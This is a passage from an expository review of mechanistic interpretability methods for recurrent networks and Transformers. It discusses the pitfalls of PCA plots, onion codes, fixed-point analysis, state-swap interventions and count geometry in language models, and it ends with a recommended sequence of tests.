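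Changing the projection method does not reliably fix this. With one easy feature, t-SNE showed the hard feature somewhat better than PCA did, but with enough easy features, the hard feature became difficult to see in t-SNE too. Lampinen and colleagues did not test recurrent networks. If the bias applies to them, the fourth bracket on a Dyck-(2,4) stack would be harder to see both because it is present only an eighth of the time and because the network can do well on most of its predictions without it.

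### Memory stored by scale

In all these cases, the missing information has its own direction, and a plot of the right components would show it. Some networks instead store several items along the same directions and distinguish them by magnitude. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found such a code in small GRUs.

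Their networks read one to nine symbols from a set of 30, then a marker, and had to repeat the symbols in order. While repeating them, each network received its previous output as input. The smallest network, with 48 units, repeated 95 per cent of sequences perfectly. The 64-unit network repeated 97 per cent perfectly, and the larger networks repeated all of them perfectly.

In the code they proposed, each symbol has a fixed vector E, and the state after reading symbols $i_1, i_2, \dots$ is roughly

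$h = s_1 E(i_1) + s_2 E(i_2) + s_3 E(i_3) + \dots$

where the scales s get smaller with each position. The vector's direction identifies the symbol, and its size gives the position. To write the sequence, the network outputs the symbol with the largest contribution, receives that symbol as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves the second symbol as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations, because the network peels off one layer at a time.

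Peeling works if each layer outweighs all the later layers combined. If each scale is γ times the one before, the later layers add up to at most γ + γ² + γ³ + … times the current one, and this sum stays below 1 for any finite sequence if γ is a half or less. A hand-built version with γ = 0.4, in which training set only the symbol vectors and the output function, repeated every validation sequence correctly. The principle is the same as in the base-3 stack, except that here the first item read has the most weight and comes out first.

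The idea came from looking at the GRUs' gates. In a 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually and together as the sequence went on, so each new symbol entered at a smaller scale. In a 1,024-unit network, the gates closed sharply at different times, so different units held different positions.

To test these readings, Csordás and colleagues edited the state at the end of the input and checked whether the network then wrote the intended sequence. For a linear code, they looked for a rotation that gave each position its own directions, then copied the components along those directions from one sequence's state to another's, much as Grant and colleagues did with counts. They also tried this with pairs of neighbouring symbols. For the onion code, they subtracted the old symbol's vector and added the new one's, both multiplied by a learned scale for that position. The table shows how often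 each edit worked, averaged over five networks of each size.

| Hidden units | Own directions for each symbol | Own directions for each pair | Scale for each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

At 48 and 64 units, only the edit based on scale works. Its accuracy fell to 21 per cent when the researchers held fixed the parameters that fit the scale to each position, so the edit depends on those scales. The same edit also works in the large networks, but this does not show that they use an onion code. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a learned set of scales can imitate gates that close one after another.

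A simplified version with a single unit shows how such a memory would look in a plot. Let each item $x_j$ be 1 or -1 with equal probability, and let

$h = \sum_j \frac{x_j}{2^j}$

Item j contributes a variance of $1/4^j$. The variances add up to about 1/3, so item j's share of the total is $3/4^j$. The first item accounts for 75 per cent of the variance, the second 18.75 per cent, the third 4.7 per cent and the ninth about 0.001 per cent.

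All of this lies on one axis, so the plot captures 100 per cent of the variance, yet most of the memory can't be read from it. Nine items give 512 evenly spaced points. On a plot 10 centimetres wide, they would be a fifth of a millimetre apart and would merge into a continuous line. Colouring the points by the first item splits the line into two halves, but colouring them by the ninth makes neighbouring points alternate in colour, which would look like noise.

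A linear probe does no better. The best single cut-off for the ninth item classifies 257 of the 512 points correctly, which is barely better than guessing. The item can still be recovered exactly by reading the stack one item at a time. The sign of h gives the first item. Subtracting $x_1/2$ from h and doubling the result moves the second item into first place, so after eight such rounds the sign gives the ninth.

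The trained networks behaved in the same way. On the 64-unit GRUs, a linear probe was right 1 per cent of the time and a small non-linear network 4 per cent, while a probe that removed one symbol at a time reached 97 per cent. When Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs of the same size without feeding their outputs back, the linear probe reached 89 per cent. Without that feedback, the networks did not receive each symbol again as input before removing it, and they learned a code that was easier to decode.

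An onion code suits tasks that use stored items in a fixed order. A stack always releases its top item first, so a small recurrent network could store brackets this way. Newman and colleagues' 20-unit LSTMs probably had little need for an onion code, though, because they had to distinguish only eight combinations (two bracket types at four levels), compared with 270 for the 64-unit GRUs (30 symbols at nine positions). Csordás and colleagues suspect that LSTMs can learn onion codes, but they tested only GRUs.

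### Components fitted to familiar inputs

A projection that preserves nearly all of a network's behaviour on familiar inputs may still fail on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using two-layer Transformers trained on 200,000 strings of Dyck-(20,10).

A Transformer looks up earlier information through attention. Each position has a query vector and a key vector, and it draws most on the earlier positions whose keys best match its query. In these networks, the second layer used attention to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket. Plots showed that the directions of the keys and queries encoded depth and their lengths encoded position, which seemed to explain how the layer found the bracket. This method closely resembled an existing hand-designed solution.

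Friedman and colleagues then replaced the 32-dimensional keys and queries with simpler versions and ran the network again. One version kept only the leading directions, computed from 1,000 training strings by essentially PCA without centring. Another replaced each vector with the nearest of a limited number of cluster centres.

With four dimensions, the network matched the original's predictions nearly 100 per cent of the time on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the four-dimensional version often disagreed with it. Agreement also fell on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the original closed about 75 per cent of the long-distance brackets correctly. An eight-dimensional version failed at depths 11 and 12 in cases the original got right. The versions based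 on clusters had the same weakness.

The leading directions captured coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lost some finer detail. Accordingly, when the simplified networks made mistakes, they tended to attend to a position an even number of steps from the right one. The coarse information was usually enough on familiar patterns.

Simplifying a network can also make it look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues forced the second layer to attend only to the best-matching position, the network behaved like the original except on deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. Anyone who described the layer as picking out one bracket would have overestimated the original network's accuracy on those strings.

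The same problem appeared in larger Transformers that predicted the next character of computer code. When a Java-trained network's keys and queries were simplified, its predictions matched the original's more often on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gaps were largest for words that had already appeared in the function. For one attention component, keeping 16 of 64 dimensions reduced agreement on those words to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. That component appeared to copy whatever had followed an earlier occurrence of the same text.

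Friedman and colleagues found no clear gap for Java functions with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because real code offers other clues to which bracket comes next. On SCAN, a dataset of robot instructions, they found no gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, but a small, consistent one when outputs were longer than in training.

Two of the likely causes apply equally to recurrent networks. Principal components computed from short or shallow strings cannot represent directions that the network uses only for longer or deeper ones, and a feature that accounts for little variance in familiar inputs can still matter for new ones. The closest recurrent parallel is the track network, which needed more components at new speeds than at familiar ones.

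The size of the effect may differ in recurrent networks. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention component at a time, whereas simplifying a hidden state changes all the information it carries forward. An error would also feed into every later step, where the update could amplify or correct it. Newman and colleagues did not run their bracket networks on simplified states, so it is unknown how many components those networks need at the training lengths, or how many more they need on strings ten times longer. In an LSTM, such a test would also have to simplify the cell state, because information removed from the hidden state could otherwise return from the cell state at the next step.

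### When two dimensions are enough

None of this means that a low-dimensional picture must be wrong. In some networks it is accurate for a known reason. Suppose the recurrent weight matrix has rank one, which means that it is the product of a column vector m and a row vector $n^\top$, and the input $u_t$ always arrives along a fixed direction b. Before squashing, the state is

$v_t = m\,(n \cdot \tanh(v_{t-1})) + b\,u_t$

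The term in brackets is a single number, so v always lies in the plane spanned by m and b, however many units the network has. A two-dimensional plot of v therefore loses no information. Squashing bends the plane into a curved surface, which may spread across more than two principal components.

*Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017) studied networks that combine a low-rank part with random connections. With the random connections, more principal components contributed to the variance, but the first two still closely resembled the directions the theory predicted. But ordinary training does not guarantee this structure. The track network, for example, had full-rank recurrent weights and needed many of the weaker patterns to perform accurately.

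A summary can also be enough for a narrow question but not for a broader one. Quemy could estimate GPT-2's uncertainty about the next token from six coordinates, but needed hundreds to reproduce its full predictions. Those six were fitted to estimate uncertainty and were not the leading principal components. Similarly, Elman's second component was a good guide to whether the subject was singular or plural, but it was never meant to predict the next word by itself.

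The best evidence that a network uses a plotted variable comes from changing that variable. When researchers held the track network's first two components at their values for a location far from the reward zone, the network did not stop anywhere on the track. When they used the values for a location at or just before the zone, it stopped everywhere. The loop in the plot therefore represents location in a way that controls the network's behaviour, although those two components alone are not enough to perform the task.

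Lampinen and colleagues (2025) accept that strongly represented features often have a causal role, but they warn against treating a successful intervention as a complete explanation. Researchers usually intervene on features that PCA or a similar method has already picked out, so they don't test the ones it missed. A strong intervention can also override other influences. Holding the track network's first two components far from the reward zone stopped the network from responding even to the cue that marked the zone, although in normal trials the cue influences where it stops.

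## Can the picture identify the algorithm, and what tests would?

If the hidden states of a bracket network line up by stack depth on a plot, an analyst might draw three conclusions, which need different evidence. The weakest is that the depth can be worked out from the hidden state. A stronger one is that the network uses the depth to choose its outputs. The strongest is that the network updates the depth by a particular rule, such as adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket.

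A probe that predicts depth on new strings shows that depth can be read from the hidden state, but not that the network uses it, because the output may not depend on the direction the probe found. For example, some of Suzgun and colleagues' LSTMs counted the length of the input in a task where length never mattered. To show that the network uses depth, researchers have to change the depth stored in a hidden state and check whether the output changes to match.

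Even a successful change to the hidden state doesn't show which rule the network uses. A network could keep one number that goes up and down, or it could count opening and closing brackets separately and compare the totals. Both rules give the same depth after every symbol. Distinguishing them requires evidence of how states change between steps, including where an altered state goes next. A scatter plot of pooled states omits these transitions, so the two slot orders for an exact stack can have identical point clouds.

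### Fixed points and linearisation

One way to study the rule is to examine where the update function F sends each state. A state h* is a fixed point if the network stays there when it receives no informative input, so that F(h*, 0) = h*. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) uses fixed points to explain how recurrent networks classify reviews as positive or negative. The networks were LSTMs, GRUs, simple recurrent networks and a fourth, gated type, trained on three sets of reviews.

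The main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three principal components explained about 90 per cent of the variance in its hidden states, far more than in an untrained network. On the plot, the state started near the centre and moved towards one end during positive reviews and towards the other during negative ones.

A running tally of good and bad words would produce a picture like this, but so would a network that picked a direction at the first strong word and then kept drifting. Neutral words can distinguish the two, because a tally should stay where it is during them while the drifting network should keep moving.

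To check, the researchers searched for states that the update leaves almost unchanged when the input is zero. They started from many states that the network visits and minimised

$q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\|h - F(h,0)\|^2$

where N is the number of hidden units. They found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve. The output weights pointed along the same curve, so movement along it directly changes the prediction. Researchers call this a line attractor, because a state that is pushed off the line returns to it, while a state on the line barely moves.

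Linearisation then describes what happens near a fixed point. For small displacements Δh, the update is approximately

$\Delta h_t = J\,\Delta h_{t-1} + K x_t$

The matrix J contains the derivatives of the update with respect to the state, and K those with respect to the input. Along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the displacement by λ. If λ is below 1 in size, the displacement falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value after

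$\tau = \frac{1}{|\ln|\lambda||}$

steps. In the Yelp network, τ was around 1,000 words for the slowest direction and around 100 for the next two. The average review has about 175 words. By the end of such a review, the first word's effect would keep 84 per cent of its size along the slowest direction and 17 per cent along a direction with τ = 100. With τ = 10, almost nothing would remain.

The same equation shows that positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions along the line of fixed points, while neutral words barely moved it. This is evidence for the rule as well as the variable, because it comes from the trained network's own update function. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found much the same mechanism in nearly every combination of architecture and dataset they tested.

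The rule is still approximate. The linear version's error was around 10 per cent over a single step, but errors accumulated, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A tally also ignores word order, so it can't explain how a network would handle "not bad". On Yelp, a classifier that used only word counts reached 93.4 per cent accuracy, and the LSTM reached 95.1 per cent. The tally therefore accounts for most of the LSTM's accuracy, and the remaining difference probably comes from something the analysis missed.

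Nobody appears to have applied this analysis to Newman and colleagues' bracket networks. It would need some adjustment because brackets have no neutral symbol, but an analyst could treat the pair `( )` as a single input, since it leaves the stack unchanged, and look for states that are the same before and after it. A network that stored only the stack should have such a state near each cluster where there is room for another bracket. If the network also had a running clock, each pair would move the state a little further along its length manifold until the clock saturated. This would show whether the states in a stretched cluster stay in place when the network reads a pair or keep moving along the cluster.

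### Clusters without attractors

A cluster can also look like a place where the hidden state comes to rest when it isn't one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained simple recurrent networks to imitate hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model switches at random between a few hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the output symbols. The networks received random numbers as input at every step and had to produce output sequences with the same statistics as those of the hidden Markov models.

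For a model with two hidden states, the network's states formed two clusters on the first two principal components, one for each of the main outputs. When the researchers switched off the noise, the network settled at the same fixed point from every starting state. With the noise on, its state travelled around a closed loop, slowly through the clusters and quickly between them, and stronger noise made the loop larger. Without these tests, the clusters could easily be mistaken for two attractors, with noise occasionally knocking the state from one to the other.

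The researchers traced the jumps to two groups of three units, which they called kick neurons. Silencing these units trapped the state in its current cluster, and doubling their activity made it overshoot the other cluster. Similar changes to control units left the switching intact. These tests support a specific account of how the network moves between clusters, which the scatter plot could not have done.

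The number of clusters was also a poor guide to the number of hidden states in the chain. When Torre and colleagues used chains of up to five hidden states, the networks matched the output statistics without forming more clusters, and made the finer distinctions through the angle between the output weights and the plane of the loop.

The study also shows a limit of fixed-point analysis. The network's single fixed point explains little about its behaviour because the network always runs with noise, so the researchers also ran it from many points in state space and measured how soon its preferred output changed. A bracket network likewise receives a symbol at every step in normal use, so an analysis with all inputs set to zero could describe behaviour that never occurs.

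### Swapping counts between sequences

Fixed points describe the network's own dynamics. Grant and colleagues instead tested specific programs by changing the network's state. The network's task was to write one response for each item it had read. Suppose a network has read one item and written one response, so it is about to stop, while another copy of it has just read three items. If they transfer only the count from the second state into the first, the first network should write three more responses and then EOS.

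They located the count with a trained rotation of the hidden space, and scored a swap as successful only if every remaining output was correct. The copied count therefore had to fall by one with each response, so the swap tests whether the network uses the count and also tests part of the rule for updating it.

The table compares two programs, one that keeps a single running count and one that counts items and responses separately. For the second program, it shows the results of swapping the item count. Grant and colleagues tested the networks on quantities both inside and outside the training set, and the figures cover networks with at least 99 per cent accuracy on the task.

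| Network | Symbols for items and responses | Running count, rotation | Item count, rotation | Running count, linear map | Item count, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Different | 95% | 48% | 99% | 92% |
| GRU | Same | 37% | 25% | 99% | 97% |
| LSTM | Different | 99% | 54% | 99% | 98% |
| LSTM | Same | 96% | 86% | 99% | 98% |

With different symbols, both architectures clearly fit the running count better. With the same symbol, the LSTM still fits it well but the GRU doesn't. The low figures are inflated, because the two states already have the same count in about 8 per cent of randomly sampled pairs, so a swap that does nothing would succeed there.

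A rotation is a strict test because it requires the count to lie at right angles to everything else in the state. A general linear map drops this requirement and fits both programs in every row. Its success shows that researchers can control the count, but it is much weaker evidence about which program the network runs.

But a linear map can't make every program fit. Grant and colleagues wrote a third program based on the odd plot of the same-symbol GRU, in which the state moves towards a fixed endpoint at a speed set by the number of items. Swaps for this program worked 58.1 per cent of the time with a rotation and 89.4 per cent with a linear map, still below the running count's 99 per cent. The program based on the plot therefore matched the network better than either counter did under a rotation, but it didn't fully explain the network.

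Grant and colleagues also trained two-layer Transformers, which learned the task just as accurately but without keeping a running count. Swapping the count in these networks worked only 11 to 13 per cent of the time. In one version, they replaced the entire first-layer vector at a single response with one from another sequence, and the network continued as before in 96.4 per cent of cases. In a recurrent network, the same swap would have replaced the network's entire memory.

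The Transformers instead gave each item a value of +1 and each response a value of -1, and recomputed the sum at every step. Swapping these values succeeded 80 to 88 per cent of the time. In the version that scored 80 per cent, some of the shortfall came from networks that used position instead of the count. Adding filler symbols to make position unreliable raised success to 93.5 per cent.

They also proved that a simplified Transformer needs at least t attention layers to carry a running state through t steps. A two-layer network has too few layers to run that program, so high accuracy on the task could not show that it was doing so.

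### Counts in large language models

Large language models also keep counts, and the geometry can be more complicated than a line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters since the last line break, although its input consists of tokens of varying length.

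A linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, even though the counts lie on a curve. The researchers averaged the model's internal vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95 per cent of the variance among these averages. In the first three components, the averages form a twisting curve that looks rather like a helix.

PCA on averages of an ordered variable can produce waves by itself, so the curve needed causal tests. When the researchers removed the leading components, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also took a line that had reached 42 characters and replaced the average vector for 42 with the average for another count. Doing this in just the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

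A curve is useful because of how attention compares two numbers. In a simplified version, the character count i is a point on a circle at angle iθ, and the line width k is a point at angle kθ. An attention head can rotate one of them by a fixed amount εθ, and their dot product is then

$\cos((k - i - \epsilon)\theta)$

The dot product is largest when ε characters remain in the line of text. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that align the two curves in roughly this way, with different offsets for different distances from the end. If both numbers lay on a straight line instead, the dot product would be proportional to ik, which grows with both numbers and has no peak near the end of the line of text.

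The researchers also used this mechanism to predict an error. Some of the heads that normally look back to the previous line break also look at "@@", a marker in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary text disrupted the line break, as expected. Of 180 two-character insertions, most had only a moderate effect, and the few that caused serious disruption were mostly related to code. Predicting a new error is good evidence for a proposed rule because the researchers did not choose the rule to fit that error.

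*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports similar geometry in Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The researchers gave the model two random strings of equal length (30, 40 or 50 characters), followed by a third, and recorded where it predicted the third would end. They then replaced the internal vectors at the closing marks of the first two strings with vectors from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. After the replacement, the predicted length of the third string was close to that of the shorter strings.

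In another task, the model had to write a sentence with a given number of words. The researchers copied length information from a different prompt into the token after the number. This changed the sentence's length only when they copied it at layers up to 18, so the model appears to read the information from that token at layer 18. Three attention heads in that layer respond more strongly as the end of the sentence approaches, and the researchers concluded that these heads count down to it.

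These tests show where the model stores the intended length and that the model uses this stored length. The evidence about shape is weaker. Dunefsky and colleagues found matching curves for length and position using PCA and similarity measures, but did not alter the curves to see whether the countdown changed. They also chose the three heads by the size of the heads' outputs.

A small recurrent network may not need a curve to represent a count. Grant and colleagues used a linear map to swap the running count along a single direction in GRUs trained with different symbols, with 94 per cent success. A line describes that count well, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku it would miss the geometry that makes the comparison work. A linear probe could perform well in both cases.

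### When the expected variable explains little

An accurate network's states may also be organised around something other than the variable an analyst expects. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained a Transformer on sequences of random symbols with a balanced string of 20 brackets scattered among them. The brackets were all of one type, so the stack state was the number of open brackets.

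The number of open brackets explained between 16 and 42 per cent of the variance in the network's states, depending on the layer, while the full sequence of brackets so far explained about 97 per cent. After seven brackets there are 35 possible sequences, and each had its own cluster in a two-dimensional projection. Colouring the clusters by the number of open brackets would show only part of what separates them.

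The comparison somewhat favours the full sequence, which determines the number of open brackets and so can't explain less variance than the number does. The network may still use the number even though it explains at most 42 per cent of the variance, because outputs can depend on directions with little variance. The bracket strings also came from a fixed training set. If that set contained only some of the 16,796 possible strings, storing the whole sequence would help the network identify which string it was reading. Even so, the result clearly shows that the number of open brackets, though an obvious summary of the task, is a poor summary of the network's state.

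Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, found a related problem with attention patterns. Earlier work had reported Transformers whose attention resembled a stack, with each position attending to the last unmatched opening bracket. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer Transformers on Dyck-(2,4), the language used for Newman and colleagues' plots. The networks chose the correct closing bracket at least 97 per cent of the time, but their attention was usually not stack-like.

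The patterns also varied widely between training runs. Across 40 random initialisations, the average squared difference between two networks' attention patterns on the same string was 2.20 with a position code and 2.27 without one, compared with 2.85 expected for completely random patterns.

Wen and colleagues prove that a Transformer can generate Dyck strings of any length even if its second layer attends equally to every earlier symbol. For example, suppose the first layer labels each bracket with its type and depth, and the second adds up all the labels. If the labels of a matched pair cancel, the sum has one term for each bracket that is still open, marked with its type and depth. The network then has a complete stack, although its attention pattern does not show it. When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention to be uniform and trained the rest of the network, it was more than 99 per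 cent accurate.

Their conclusion applies to examining one component in isolation and does not imply that such networks are impossible to understand. Recurrent networks have no attention patterns, but an analyst who plots an LSTM's hidden state without its cell state also risks being misled by looking at only one component.

Even with access to every weight, explaining a small recurrent network completely is hard. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, released a collection of tiny trained networks called AlgZoo as a challenge for researchers. One of its recurrent networks reads ten numbers and is trained to identify the position of the second largest. It has 16 hidden units and 432 weights, 256 of them in the recurrent connections. When ARC released the collection, it had not fully explained this network despite substantial effort, and the largest network it believed it more or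 less understood had 32 weights. Newman and colleagues' smallest LSTM has 1,600 weights in its recurrent connections alone.

### An order of tests

A narrow claim, such as that a bracket network stores the second bracket on its stack and uses it later, is much easier to test than a full account of the network. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, since a reading that fails them probably isn't worth testing with an intervention.

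1. Fit the axes on one set of strings and project a separate set onto them. The clusters, or the order along a band, should still be there. Use the same axes for short and long strings.

2. Compare the plot with simple baselines. Make the same plot for the untrained network with the same starting weights, and measure how well random planes separate the states. A number such as the ambiguity score is better than judging by eye. If the untrained network gives a similar result, the plot is not evidence that training produced the structure.

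3. Train probes on short strings and test them on longer and more deeply nested ones. Use a separate probe for each position in the stack. If accuracy falls, train a new probe on some of the long strings and test it on others. If the new probe succeeds, the network still had the information but in a different form. If it fails, the information may be gone, or it may be in a form that this kind of probe can't read.

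4. Change the state and let the network continue. For example, take the stacks `( [` and `[ [` and swap only the part of the state that seems to hold the lower bracket. The next prediction should stay the same, but after the network reads `]`, its preferred closing bracket should switch. In an LSTM, the swap has to cover both the hidden state and the cell state. Swaps between states with the same lower bracket should change nothing, and random directions of the same size should not produce the predicted switch.

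5. Use further symbols to test the update rule. After the swap, push another bracket and check where the changed bracket is now stored. If the stack shifts at each push, the bracket should have moved to the directions for the next slot. If each bracket keeps its slot, it should still be in the same directions. This distinguishes the two slot orders. For a supposed clock, the corresponding test is to move a late state back along its length manifold, much as Dräger removed one of the remaining copies.

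6. Repeat the whole analysis on networks trained from different random seeds, without adjusting the method for each one. Dräger's second set of copying networks shows why this matters. Networks that had learned the same task differed in how much they retained of the original instruction, so an analyst who had trained only one could have drawn either conclusion about how such networks count.
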